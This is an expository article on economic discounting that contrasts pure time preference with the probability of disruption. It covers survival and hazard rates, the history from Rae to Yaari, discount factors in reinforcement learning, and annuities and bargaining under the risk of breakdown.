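# Discounting the Future: Time Preference or the Probability of Disruption

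## What is discounting, and what is a hazard rate?

In economics and decision theory, discounting means giving a future benefit less weight than the same benefit today. Economists use it in models of saving and borrowing, and governments use it to compare a project's present cost with gains that arrive decades later. An agent may discount because it cares less about later times or because it suspects they won't come.

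Take two invented agents. The impatient agent is certain of the future but weights each year's utility at 95% of the year before. The doubtful agent weights all years equally but expects a 5% chance each year of disruption: an event, such as death, a broken promise or extinction, after which its plan yields nothing more. (Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own lights, with zero for getting nothing.)

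Suppose each agent can take 100 units of utility now or 104 in a year. The impatient agent multiplies 104 by 0.95, gets 98.8, and takes the 100. The doubtful agent sees a 95% chance of 104 and a 5% chance of nothing, which also averages 98.8, so it takes the 100 too. Both break even at about 105.3, so both would wait for 106. Someone who watched them respond to a thousand offers like these couldn't tell which was which. This raises the question of whether there is a fact about which of the two a given person is.

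Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, distinguish time discounting from time preference. Time discounting covers any reason for caring less about a future consequence, including uncertainty. Time preference is narrower and means preferring utility now to utility later simply because it comes sooner, even when the later utility is certain. Both agents engage in time discounting, but only the impatient agent has a time preference. The distinction matters when measuring time preference because, as Halevy (2005) notes in *Diminishing Impatience*, an outside observer can see only time discounting.

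### Weights on later utility

The doubtful agent calculated an expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. In the standard theory of rational choice, an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Here there are only two possible outcomes and one has zero utility, so the expected utility is just the other outcome's probability times its utility. This is why the calculation looks so much like the impatient agent's.

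For plans that stretch over many years, economists use a discount function D(k), the weight that an agent's choices give to utility at a delay of k years. The present gets weight 1, so D(0) = 1. An agent that consumes c₀ now, c₁ next year and so on ranks its plans by

U = u(c₀) + D(1)u(c₁) + D(2)u(c₂) + …

where u(c) is the utility of consuming c in a single year. The discount factor, γ, is the ratio of one year's weight to the weight of the year before. If γ is the same every year, as it is for both agents, then D(k) = γᵏ, and economists call the discounting exponential. They often quote a rate in place of a factor. For time preference the rate is ρ, with γ = 1/(1 + ρ), so the impatient agent's factor of 0.95 amounts to a rate of about 5.3% a year.

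Adding up the years like this assumes that each year's utility is independent of what the agent consumes in other years. Paul Samuelson, the economist who introduced the model, later conceded that the wine he drank yesterday affects how he trades off wine against milk today. The model also assumes that the same weights apply to every kind of good. *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, a philosophical paper on the model, gives the example of an agent who must discount apples exactly as it discounts oranges.

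### Why money misleads

All of this concerns utility, but most of the discounting that people meet in daily life concerns money, and the two discount rates can be completely different. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, gave one reason. Anyone who can borrow and lend at an interest rate r must be equally pleased with an extra £1 now and an extra £(1 + r) in a year, because they can always swap one for the other. Their discount rate for money is therefore r, however they weigh present against future utility.

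Inflation and growing wealth have a similar effect. Suppose a third person gives next year's utility its full weight and has no doubt that it will come, but expects prices to rise by 3% over the year and her own consumption, after inflation, to rise by 2%. Her utility is logarithmic, so the value to her of a little extra consumption is inversely proportional to how much she already consumes. A small sum next year then has to be 1.03 × 1.02 = 1.0506 times as large to do her as much good as it would now. She therefore asks for about $105 next year in place of $100 today, which is almost exactly what the other two ask for.

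Real measurements have this problem. Frederick and colleagues discuss a 1989 study by Benzion, Rapoport and Yagil, which asked respondents to imagine that a "financially solid" public institute owed them money but was temporarily short of funds. Respondents said what later sum would be as good as immediate payment, and their answers implied discount rates of between 9% and 60% a year. But the respondents had lived through three-digit inflation, could have earned interest, and may well have expected to be richer by the time the money came. They were also probably unsure that an institute short of funds would pay. Frederick and colleagues conclude that such factors could explain the entire measured discount, without any time preference. They claim only that this is possible, but the possibility makes a discount rate for money, taken alone, very weak evidence of impatience.

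### From a yearly chance to a weight

The doubtful agent's 5% is the chance of disruption in a year, given that it hasn't already come. Of 10,000 plans like the doubtful agent's, disruption ends 500 in the first year, leaving 9,500. In the second year it ends 5% of those, or 475, leaving 9,025. In the third it ends about 451, leaving about 8,574. The chances of getting through one, two and three years are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.86, and these are the weights that the doubtful agent's choices give to utility at those dates. Subtracting five percentage points a year would instead give 0.85 in the third year and make disruption certain by the twentieth. The weight is 0.60 after ten years and about 0.08 after fifty.

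The chance that disruption has not come by time t is the survival probability, S(t). Disruption can strike on any day of the year, so it is cleaner to let time run continuously and to speak of a hazard rate, h(t): the chance per unit of time that disruption comes now, given that it has not come yet. Halevy sets out how the two fit together. Let f(t) be the probability density of disruption at time t. Then

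h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

Survival falls exactly as fast as disruption arrives, so f(t) = −S′(t). That makes h(t) the speed at which the logarithm of S(t) is falling. Adding up the fall from time 0, when S is 1, gives

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

The survival probability S(t) falls exponentially with the total hazard between now and t. When the hazard rate is a constant h, that total is ht, so S(t) = exp(−ht).

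A 5% chance of disruption over a year corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.0513 per year, since exp(−0.0513) = 0.95. The rate is slightly above 0.05 because at each moment it applies only to the probability that no disruption has happened yet, which shrinks over the year. The gap hardly matters for small risks, but it does for large ones. For example, a hazard rate of 1 per year still leaves a 37% chance of getting through the year without disruption.

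The integral is useful when the hazard rate changes over time. Suppose the rate is 0.10 during the first year and 0.02 from then on. Survival is then 0.90 after one year, lower than the doubtful agent's 0.95, but 0.87 after three years, slightly higher than the doubtful agent's 0.86. Promises may follow this pattern. In Halevy's example, a promised reward might easily fall through within the first week, but if a promise for a year from now is kept, a promise for a week after that is safer. The hazard rate for human mortality, by contrast, rises with age after childhood.

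### Learning from survival, and keeping to a plan

An agent that reasons well has to treat each year that passes without disruption as evidence. The standard way is Bayesian updating, which removes the possibilities that the evidence has excluded and scales up the rest so that their probabilities again add up to 1. An agent that has reached time t should put its chance of reaching a later time s at S(s)/S(t). The doubtful agent begins with a 60% chance of reaching year ten. If it reaches year nine, its chance of reaching year ten is 0.599/0.630, or 95%. This doesn't mean the original 60% was wrong, since most of the risk it included has now passed.

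An agent is time-consistent if it never wants to depart from its earlier plan unless it gets unexpected news. If the impatient agent must choose today between 100 units in year ten and 104 units in year eleven, the weights are 0.599 and 0.569 and the options are worth 59.9 and 59.2, so it plans to take the 100. When year ten arrives, the weights are 1 and 0.95 and the options are worth 100 and 98.8. It still takes the 100, because the choice depends only on the ratio of the two weights, which hasn't changed. The doubtful agent gets the same numbers after updating on its survival to year ten. Its survival is in a sense news, but the plan only covered the case in which it survived.

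Ramsey saw that if the discount rate varies with how far ahead people look, generations will disagree about how much to save. Suppose people in 1928 apply a higher rate to the first fifty years than to later years. They will compare enjoyments in 2000 with enjoyments in 2050 at the lower rate, but people alive in 2000 will make the same comparison at the higher rate. The economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 that, when the future is certain, only a constant rate avoids this kind of conflict.

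Many people seem to have a discount rate that changes with the delay. Offered $100 today or $120 in a week, they take the $100, but they would wait the extra week if both payments were a year further off. Economists call this diminishing impatience, which means minding a given delay less when it lies further in the future. A common model is hyperbolic discounting, with a discount function such as 1/(1 + kt), whose rate falls as the delay t grows. The constant k sets how steep the fall is. These two answers alone don't make people inconsistent, because they gave both at one sitting and, as *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* stresses, a reversal requires two dates. They contradict themselves only if, a year later, they take the $100 after all.

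### Taste and risk in the early literature

The Scottish economist John Rae gave both explanations of discounting in *Statement of Some New Principles on the Subject of Political Economy* (1834), the book that made choice over time a subject of its own. Rae asked why some societies build for the distant future and others don't. He held that if life and its pleasures lasted for ever, and reason alone guided people, they would give a pleasure fifty years off the same attention as one fifty minutes off. But life is "the most uncertain of all things", so people behave like the doubtful agent: sailors and soldiers squander their pay, and colonists who spend freely in deadly climates turn frugal when they move somewhere healthy. Rae also described the impatient agent. He thought that a pleasure within reach rouses a passion that a distant one does not, and that hardly anyone would value a good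 in twelve years as much as the same good today, even if both were equally certain. He measured people's regard for the future by how long they would wait to double what they gave up. If the doubling is in utility, the two agents are equal on this measure too, at about thirteen and a half years.

Ramsey later separated taste from risk. He thought it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments as such, though he worked out what would follow from a constant rate, with an illustration in which the weight of utility halves every hundred years (about 0.7% a year). He mostly left out risk, and named future wars and earthquakes as the most serious thing he had neglected. He worried that they would destroy a nation's savings, which differs from the doubtful agent's problem because the people would still be there. Fisher, in *The Theory of Interest* (1930), combined taste and risk again.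 He defined impatience as the percentage by which someone prefers a certain dollar now to an equally certain dollar a year from now, which looks like pure taste. But his list of characteristics that make a person impatient includes emphasis on the shortness and uncertainty of life, alongside a weak will and short-sightedness. The spendthrift sailors also reappear in his account, now described as mostly unmarried. Fisher argued that for parents, whose plans extend beyond their own lives, the risk of an early death is instead a reason to save and to buy life insurance.

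Samuelson's discounted utility model of 1937 combined all of these motives into a single number, the discount rate. *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) shows that Samuelson was trying to measure utility, and used choices over time because they force a person to compare differences in utility. He took the rate to be constant "for simplicity" and called it "completely arbitrary" to suppose that people maximise such a sum. Economists still adopted the model almost at once. Anyone who fitted it to the impatient agent and the doubtful agent would report the same rate for both, and would most likely call it time preference. *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari, 1965) explicitly included the risk of death in the choice between consuming and saving. Since then, according to Halevy, economists have understood that this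 risk and time preference enter the agent's utility symmetrically.

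## When do impatience and doubt lead to the same choices?

The impatient agent and the doubtful agent agree not only about single payments but also about plans that yield some utility every year, however long the plan runs. The proof depends on five assumptions, and the two agents can make different choices if any assumption fails.

### Adding up by year

Let u₀ be the utility that a plan yields this year, u₁ the utility it yields next year, and so on. Disruption can't take away u₀, which arrives at once. The doubtful agent's possible futures look like this:

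| When disruption comes | Chance | Utility collected |
|---|---|---|
| During the first year | 5% | u₀ |
| During the second year | 4.75% | u₀ + u₁ |
| During the third year | 4.51% | u₀ + u₁ + u₂ |
| Later | 85.74% | u₀ + u₁ + u₂ + u₃ and perhaps more |

The agent can find its expected utility by multiplying each row's total by its chance and adding up the rows. It gets the same answer by multiplying each year's utility by the chance of receiving it and adding up the years. u₀ appears in every row, so its probability is 1. u₁ appears in every row except the top one, so its probability is 0.95. Likewise, the probability is 0.9025 for u₂ and 0.8574 for u₃. The probabilities for u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the survival probabilities S(1), S(2) and S(3).

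The general proof does the same thing with symbols. Let Iₜ equal 1 if disruption has not come by year t and 0 if it has. The total that the agent collects is then I₀u₀ + I₁u₁ + I₂u₂ + …, because the years after disruption drop out. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, and the expectation of Iₜ is the chance that it equals 1, which is S(t). So

E[total utility] = u₀ + S(1)u₁ + S(2)u₂ + …

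(If the plan never ends, this regrouping is safe as long as the terms on the right have a finite sum when one ignores their signs. A constant hazard and a ceiling on each year's utility guarantee that.)

The argument so far does not assume a constant hazard. If the chance of disruption is 5% every year, then S(t) = 0.95ᵗ and the right-hand side becomes u₀ + 0.95u₁ + 0.95²u₂ + …, which is how the impatient agent values the plan. The two agents therefore agree on the value of every plan and rank all plans alike. They also agree about lotteries between plans, such as a coin toss between two careers, provided that the lottery is independent of disruption.

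The two agents also use up a fixed stock at the same rate. Halevy analyses an agent that has such a stock to consume over an uncertain lifetime, a version of Strotz's problem of how to eat a cake over time. Under the best plan, a little more cake adds the same weighted utility at every date. Suppose the utility of a year's eating is the square root of the amount eaten. The benefit of a little more cake is then inversely proportional to that square root. Since the weights fall by 5% a year, the square root must also fall by 5% a year, and the amount eaten by 9.75%. Both agents therefore eat 9.75% of the remaining cake each year. Although they make the same choices, their outcomes differ. The impatient agent lives long enough to eat all but an arbitrarily small part of its cake, whereas the doubtful agent has a roughly even chance of dying with nearly a quarter or more of its cake left.

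### Mixtures of taste and risk

Real people may well be both impatient and doubtful. Yaari's model of consumption under an uncertain lifetime covers this case, and Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, shows how it follows from the same kind of rearrangement. Let a(t) be the weight that a person would give to utility at time t if it were certain to come. It reflects time preference alone. Someone who dies at time T has a lifetime utility of

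∫₀ᵀ a(t)u(c(t)) dt.

T is uncertain, with probability density f(T), so expected utility is the average of this quantity over all possible values of T. Utility at any given time t counts only in the lives that last beyond t, and the total probability of those lives is S(t). Collecting terms by date, which in calculus is an integration by parts, gives

expected utility = ∫₀^∞ S(t)a(t)u(c(t)) dt.

The discount function is therefore a product, D(t) = S(t)a(t). The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the rate at which D(t) falls is the hazard rate plus the rate of time preference. If both are constant,

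D(t) = exp(−(ρ + h)t).

Here ρ is a continuous rate, like h, so the impatient agent's 5.3% a year becomes 5.13%, the same as the doubtful agent's hazard rate.

A total rate of 5.13% is compatible with any split between time preference and hazard rate. Besides the impatient and doubtful agents, it fits someone with a time preference of 2% and a hazard rate of 3.13%, or someone who slightly prefers later utility, with ρ at −1%, but faces a hazard rate of 6.13%. Subtracting the person's risk of death, as given in a mortality table, would isolate time preference only if the person believed the table and had no other doubts about the future.

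If the hazard rate varies, impatient and doubtful agents may agree only on the day they make their plans. Suppose a doubtful agent faces the earlier example's hazard rate, which drops from 0.10 to 0.02 after the first year. An impatient agent could attach the same weights to delays of one year, two years and so on, and today the two would make identical plans. A year later, the doubtful agent has survived and gives a one-year delay a weight of 0.98, while the impatient agent still gives it about 0.90 and so wants to depart from its plan. Halevy proves the general result for agents whose time preference depends only on the delay and who update on their survival. They are time-consistent exactly when their time preference is exponential, whatever the shape of the hazard rate.

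### What the proof needs

The proof that a constant hazard and a constant time preference yield the same choices uses five conditions.

1. **Utility adds up over periods.** A novelist who gets nothing out of half a book can't give the first year of writing a fixed value, since its value depends on whether the second year arrives.
2. **The agent maximises expected utility.** An agent that treats a 5% risk as though it were a 10% risk discounts faster than its chance of survival falls.
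3. **The agent's actions do not change the hazard.** If they do, each plan has its own survival curve and no single list of weights fits them all, so the doubtful agent may spend on safety when the impatient agent sees nothing to buy.
4. **What follows disruption has a fixed value.** If the agent can affect it, for instance by leaving money to its children or giving up that money for an annuity, the doubtful agent's sum contains terms that the impatient agent's sum lacks.
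5. **The hazard is known.** An agent that is unsure of the hazard rate has to average over several survival curves, and an average of different exponential curves isn't exponential.

The value of disruption in the fourth condition doesn't have to be zero. Suppose the doubtful agent expects a good afterlife and can't change how good it is or when it starts. The afterlife then adds the same amount to the expected utility of every plan, so it doesn't affect which plan is best.

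When the hazard is unknown, the doubtful agent can still weight each year's utility by its overall chance of reaching that year. But the weights no longer fall by a constant factor of 0.95 each year, so the agent no longer matches an exponential discounter.

### A certain 20 and an average of 20

Suppose a plan yields one unit of utility every year, starting now. The impatient agent values it at 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. By the proof, the doubtful agent also values it at 20. Both agents would therefore give up the plan for 21 units today but not for 19.

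The impatient agent knows that it will receive one unit a year for ever, and 20 is what this stream is worth to it now. The doubtful agent's 20 is an average over totals that vary widely. The number of units it collects has a geometric distribution, which describes the number of tries up to and including the first event when each try has the same chance p of producing it. The mean is 1/p, or 20. The variance is (1 − p)/p², which is 0.95/0.0025 = 380, so the standard deviation is about 19.5, nearly as large as the mean. The agent has a 5% chance of getting only the first unit and a 4.6% chance of getting more than 60. In just over half of cases it gets 14 or fewer.

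The doubtful agent doesn't mind this spread, so it would not ask for less than 20 units in exchange. In expected utility theory, the utility numbers already reflect attitudes to risk, and an agent that follows the theory cares only about their average. Since this agent's lifetime utility is a plain sum, getting 40 units instead of 20 is exactly as good for it as getting nothing instead of 20 is bad. That is a substantive assumption about its attitude to a short life, and Bommier rejects it in favour of a model in which people are averse to risk over how long they live.

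### Discount factors in reinforcement learning

The same equivalence appears in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The standard model of the program's task is a Markov decision process. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, define it by a set of states, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the reward for each action in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected sum of its rewards, with the reward after t steps multiplied by γᵗ.

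The discount factor γ can be read as a continuation probability. To any decision process, we can add a state that yields no reward and that the program can never leave. At every step, the program falls into this state with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise the process continues as before. The chance that the program follows any particular path for t steps without falling in is then γᵗ times what it was in the original process. The expected reward at step t shrinks by the same factor, so the plain sum of expected rewards in the new process equals the discounted sum in the original. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) gives this result for processes that stop at a random time beyond the program's control, as when someone shuts down a robot or an engine fails in bad weather. With γ = 0.99, the program has a 1% chance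 of stopping at each step and lasts 100 steps on average.

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, emphasise that every policy has the same value under both processes from every starting point, which is a stronger result than the two sharing a best policy. An engineer can therefore train a robot in a simulator where nothing ever breaks, apply a discount factor of 0.99, and get the best policy for a robot with a 1% chance of breaking down at each step.

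In *Death and Discounting*, Shwartz uses the same equivalence to show that adding discounted sums with different discount factors generally represents a process about which the decision-maker has only partial information, rather than a process with several time scales. The survival reading makes this plausible. If a designer gives equal weight to two discounted sums, one with a factor of 0.9 and one with a factor of 0.99, the reward at step t gets a weight of ½(0.9ᵗ) + ½(0.99ᵗ). This is the survival probability of someone who faces either a 10% or a 1% chance of stopping at each step and doesn't know which.

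A single discount factor is often a poor model of stopping. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that it may be inaccurate when the chance of stopping depends on the state or the action, as it does for a robot that can choose whether to walk near a cliff. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, instead lets the factor depend on the whole transition (the current state, the action and the next state). The weight on a later reward is the product of the factors for all the transitions leading to it. A factor of 0 ends the task at that transition, and a factor of 1 lets it continue without discounting. If a routine stops with probability β on arriving in a state, the factor for arriving there is 1 − β.

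White also shows that if the factor for a transition is random, only its average matters. The impatient agent's factor is 0.95 every year. The doubtful agent's factor is 1 in a year without disruption and 0 in a year with it, which also averages 0.95. The average is enough only if each year's draw is independent of the earlier ones once the state is known. This condition doesn't hold for an agent that is unsure of its hazard rate, because surviving one year makes it more likely that the rate is low and that the agent will survive the next.

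Once the discount factor depends on what the program does, the program has a reason to seek out or avoid the transitions that cut off its future. In White's simulations, a taxi has to collect a passenger on a small grid and drive to a destination, with a penalty for nearly every step and an extra penalty for turning. In one version, White set the factor to 0 in the state where the taxi stands at the pickup point with the passenger aboard. The taxi picked up the passenger, drove one square away, and then shuttled back and forth forever. Returning to the pickup point removed all later penalties from its calculation, so shuttling had a lower total penalty than completing the trip.

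In another version, White applied the discount factor when the taxi picked up the passenger. With a factor of 0, the taxi ignored the turns it would have to make after the pickup, so its trip had a total cost of 8. With a factor of 0.1, it took those turns into account and found the best route, at a cost of 7.7. White chose 0.1 to make the taxi learn a good route. The number could also be described as a 90% chance that the world ends at the pickup, but nothing in the simulation ends there.

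*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) starts from seven axioms for rational choice over sequences of events and arrives at a discount factor that may depend on the state and the action. A fixed factor is then a special case that needs its own justification. Yeh (2024), in *Dynamic Programming with State-Action-Dependent Discounting*, derives a condition under which the usual methods for finding the best policy still work with variable factors.

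### Discounting as a computing aid

White's 0.1 represents neither impatience nor doubt, and the same is true of many ordinary discount factors. Dewanto and Gallagher call a factor artificial when it is part of the solution method rather than the problem. The most basic reason to use one is to keep sums finite. A policy that earns one unit per step forever and a policy that earns two both have infinite totals, so their totals can't show that the second is better. With a factor of 0.95, the totals are 20 and 40.

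Discounting also makes the calculations converge. Many algorithms start with a guess at the value of each state and revise it repeatedly, setting it to the highest available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the estimated value of what comes next. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less. With γ = 0.95, an error of 20 units is sure to fall below 0.01 within 149 rounds. With γ = 0.99, the same reduction is guaranteed only after 757 rounds, and with γ = 1 it isn't guaranteed at all.

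When a program estimates values from its own experience, distant rewards also add a lot of noise, because so much can happen before they arrive. A lower discount factor reduces the noise by shortening the period that matters. At 0.95, the first 90 steps of a constant stream of rewards account for 99% of its value, compared with the first 459 steps at 0.99. But lowering the factor also introduces a systematic error, because the program is then solving a more short-sighted problem than the one its designer cares about.

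Designers often want a high average reward per step over the long run, and discounting approximates that goal. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, a policy's discounted value multiplied by (1 − γ) approaches its long-run average. In a process with finitely many states and actions, the same policy is also optimal for every factor above some threshold less than 1. A designer who picks a factor above this threshold gets the far-sighted policy and keeps the computational benefits of discounting. Dewanto and Gallagher stress that the threshold is hard to determine. In their test of a standard learning algorithm, high factors slowed learning and low ones led to worse policies.

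A constant discount factor γ does not affect how policies rank if each policy is scored by averaging its discounted value over all states, weighted by how often the policy visits them in the long run. White gives this result, as do Dewanto and Gallagher. The score equals the average reward per step divided by (1 − γ). Each reward is counted with full weight from the step on which it arrives, with weight γ from the step before, with weight γ² from the step before that, and so on, so every reward has the same total weight. Changing γ therefore multiplies every policy's score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

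Fedus and colleagues noted in 2019 that recent work had treated the discount factor as another setting to tune in a learning algorithm. Researchers who do interpret it don't always separate a preference for early rewards from risk. Dewanto and Gallagher list the time value of rewards separately from the risk of termination, but their time value includes both a preference for early rewards and the risk that a commercial venture fails.

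Whether a choice is a mistake depends on what the discount factor represents. Suppose a robot can do a job that earns one unit at every step, or can spend ten steps earning nothing while it learns a job that earns two. Learning the second job is better when 2γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.933. A robot with a factor of 0.9 therefore takes the first job. If it really has a 10% chance of breaking down at each step, this is the right decision, and more computing power would not change it. If its designer chose 0.9 only to make learning faster and wants the highest long-run income, the decision is wrong, and the designer should raise the factor.

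## Which choices would tell impatience and doubt apart?

The impatient agent and the doubtful agent choose alike as long as all five conditions of the proof hold, so an observer could tell them apart by breaking one. The observer could let the agents alter the hazard, sell them insurance against it, or change what they get when disruption comes. New evidence about the hazard would also separate them, as would a chance to add utility to past years, though that is possible only in a thought experiment.

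### Paying for safety

Suppose each agent has the plan that yields one unit of utility a year, starting now, and values it at 20. A seller offers a device that permanently cuts the yearly hazard from 5% to 4%, in exchange for a fixed share of every year's utility. The device raises the doubtful agent's chance of reaching the next year to 0.96, so its plan is now worth 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25. The agent will trade away as much as 20% of each year's utility for the device, because 25 × 0.8 = 20.

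The impatient agent would not give up any utility for the device, because it is already certain to reach every year and has no hazard to reduce. Giving up even 1% of each year's utility would lower the value of its plan from 20 to 19.8.

A device that works for only one year is worth much less. If it cuts the hazard to 4% this year, and the hazard then returns to 5%, the doubtful agent's plan is worth 1 + 0.96 × 20 = 20.2, so the agent would pay at most 0.2 units. In general, a small one-off cut in the hazard is worth the size of the cut times the value of carrying on, here 0.01 × 20. The same rule determines how much extra a dangerous job must pay. A job that raises the doubtful agent's hazard to 6% for one year has to make that year better by 0.2 units. If the hazard stays at 6% permanently, the plan's value falls to 16.7, and every year has to be 20% better to make up for it. The impatient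 agent would take either job for any improvement, however small.

Refusing the device doesn't prove that an agent is impatient. It may doubt that the device works, or it may think that its future years are hardly better than nothing. Choices about saving reveal very little about this last point. With a fixed hazard, adding one unit to the utility of every year raises the value of all plans equally and leaves their ranking alone. But it doubles what the safety device is worth to the doubtful agent, from 5 units to 10. (Whether choices can ever fully separate an agent's beliefs from its utilities is a more general problem.)

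Most people probably have some time preference and some doubt. Someone with a 3% hazard might also multiply next year's utility by 0.979 out of time preference. Her total discount factor would be 0.97 × 0.979, or about 0.95, so she too would value the plan at 20.

| Agent | Value now | Hazard one point lower | No hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient, no hazard to begin with | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Mixed, 3% hazard | 20 | 24.9 | 48.5 |
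| Doubtful, 5% hazard | 20 | 25 | No finite limit |

The mixed person would give up almost as much as the doubtful agent to cut the hazard by one percentage point. Her choice shows that she thinks there is a risk, but we can infer very little from it about how much of her discounting comes from that risk. An offer to remove the hazard altogether is more informative, because only time preference would then reduce the plan's value. She would give up at most 59% of each year's utility for this, while the doubtful agent would give up any share short of 100%, because it weights all years equally and would then have endless years to come. This difference affects how much a society should spend on preventing its own extinction.

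### Insuring against a long life

In the cake example, the doubtful agent may die with a lot of cake left over. A life annuity solves this problem. The buyer pays a sum and gets an income for life, and the money left over when buyers die helps to pay the survivors. An annuity is actuarially fair if its price equals the expected value of the payments.

Suppose the cake has 20 slices and earns no interest, and a year's utility is again the square root of the slices eaten. Without an annuity, each agent eats 1.95 slices in the first year and 9.75% less every year after that. With a 5% hazard, an annuity of one slice a year for life, starting now, has a fair price of 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20 slices. The doubtful agent can therefore swap its cake for one slice a year until it dies, which raises its expected utility from 14.3 to 20. An insurer that knows the impatient agent will live forever can't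 make it a similar offer, because no one in its position dies and leaves cake to the others, so it goes on eating 9.75% less each year.

The general result follows from a condition on how fast consumption grows under the best plan. Suppose that savings earn a rate i. If the plan is the best one available, the agent can't gain by spending a little less at one moment and a little more just afterwards. A unit saved grows at rate i, so the benefit of an extra unit of consumption, after discounting, must fall at rate i. That discounted benefit is

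exp(−(ρ + h)t) u′(c(t)),

where u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption. The first part falls at rate ρ + h, which means that u′(c) has to fall at the remaining rate, i − ρ − h. Assume that u′(c) = c^(−θ), where θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as consumption rises. (It is 1 for logarithmic utility and ½ for the square root.) If consumption grows at rate g, then u′(c) falls at rate θg, and so

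θg = i − ρ − h.

Without annuities, savings earn the ordinary interest rate r, and the condition is θg = r − ρ − h. A higher hazard rate tilts consumption towards the present exactly as a higher rate of time preference does.

Fair annuities raise the return to survivors. Suppose that 10,000 people each put £100 into a fund for a year, and that 500 of them die. The other 9,500 share the money, so each gets £105.26 before interest. In continuous time the extra return equals the hazard rate, so that i = r + h and

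θg = (r + h) − ρ − h = r − ρ.

The hazard no longer affects planned consumption, but time preference still does. When r is zero, someone who is only doubtful will plan for level consumption, whereas someone with a time preference will still plan for it to fall. *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari* describes Yaari's 1965 result in similar terms, saying that a rational consumer without annuities gradually lowers their standard of living, while one with annuities doesn't have to.

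The cancellation also works when the hazard rises with age, as long as the extra return rises with it. Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, illustrates Yaari's model with a Gompertz law, under which the hazard rate grows exponentially with age. His settings imply a hazard rate of about 0.8% a year at 65 and 6.7% at 85. Without annuities, a retiree with logarithmic utility whose rate of time preference equals the interest rate plans for her consumption to fall at these same rates. With fair annuities, she plans to consume the same amount at both ages.

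All of this depends on the annuity being fairly priced for its buyer. Suppose an insurer wrongly believes that the impatient agent faces a 5% hazard of death and sells it an annuity priced for that risk. The impatient agent then earns the extra return without facing the risk. That return offsets its time preference exactly as it offsets the doubtful agent's hazard, so the two agents again consume at the same rate, because they have the same discount function and now the same budget.

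An observer must therefore know the true hazard independently and assume that the buyer knows it too. If the insurer uses a hazard rate of h but the buyer believes it is h′, the growth condition becomes θg = r − ρ − (h′ − h), so a buyer who overestimates the risk of dying looks just like one with a higher rate of time preference.

How people spend the income from an annuity helps much more to tell impatience from doubt than whether they buy one. *Annuities and Individual Welfare* shows that, when markets are complete, people should put all their wealth into annuities if they don't want to leave a bequest and the annuities pay survivors more, after costs, than otherwise matching investments. These conditions are much weaker than Yaari's, since people need not discount exponentially or maximise expected utility, and the annuities need not be actuarially fair. Patient and impatient people should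 therefore both buy annuities.

Few people do, and economists disagree about why. According to *My Lunch with Professor Menahem Yaari*, Yaari suggested that people know their tastes may change and that current annuities don't let them adapt, while many behavioural economists attribute it to an irrational bias. Either way, economists can observe few fully insured people whose spending they could use to infer time preference.

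### Bargaining when talks may collapse

Adding something of fixed value after disruption doesn't change an agent's choices if the agent can't affect when disruption comes. The afterlife in the earlier example worked this way. A negotiator, however, can end the risk that the talks will collapse by accepting the offer on the table, so what the negotiator would get after a collapse affects which offers are worth accepting.

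*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares time preference and the risk of breakdown as reasons to settle. In both of its models, two people take turns proposing a division until one of them accepts. Suppose Anna and Ben are dividing a surplus of 1, and each person's utility equals their share.

First let them be impatient, with a discount factor of γ per round. Whoever is proposing will offer the other person just enough to make refusal pointless. Let x be the share that a proposer keeps. Someone who refuses becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth γx now. The offer must therefore satisfy

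1 − x = γx, so x = 1/(1 + γ).

With γ = 0.95, the proposer keeps 0.513. As the rounds get shorter, γ approaches 1 and the advantage of going first disappears, leaving each person with half. This is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies in which both people act in their own interest at every stage, so neither can gain from a threat they wouldn't carry out.

Now suppose that neither minds waiting, but each refusal has a chance p of ending the talks for good. If a collapse leaves both with nothing, refusing is worth (1 − p)x. This is the same equation with 1 − p in place of γ, so a 5% chance of collapse gives the same 0.513, and Anna and Ben behave as if they were impatient.

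The equivalence fails if Anna would get 0.2 after a collapse and Ben would still get nothing. Let x be Anna's share when she proposes and y her share when Ben proposes. Ben has to offer her what she would expect from refusing:

y = (1 − p)x + 0.2p.

Anna has to do the same for Ben, who gets nothing in a collapse:

1 − x = (1 − p)(1 − y).

With p at 5%, Anna gets 0.610 when she proposes and 0.590 when Ben does. As p approaches zero, her share approaches 0.6 in both cases. In the lecture slides *ECO2030*, Osborne (2018) gives the general rule for people with linear utility, under which each gets their breakdown payoff plus half of what agreement adds to the two payoffs. Here agreement adds 0.8, so Anna gets 0.2 + 0.4. With impatience instead of a risk of collapse, her share approaches 0.5 as the impatience approaches zero.

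It may seem that an impatient Anna could get the same result by threatening to walk away with her 0.2. But walking away would be her own choice, and she wouldn't make it when she can get about half by staying. Osborne shows that an option to leave affects the agreement only if it is worth more than the person would get without it. Raising Anna's 0.2 to 0.3 would increase her share to 0.65 if the talks might collapse by chance, but an option to leave with 0.3 would still get her only half. (The result is sensitive to timing. There may be several equilibria if a person can leave after the other side has refused an offer.)

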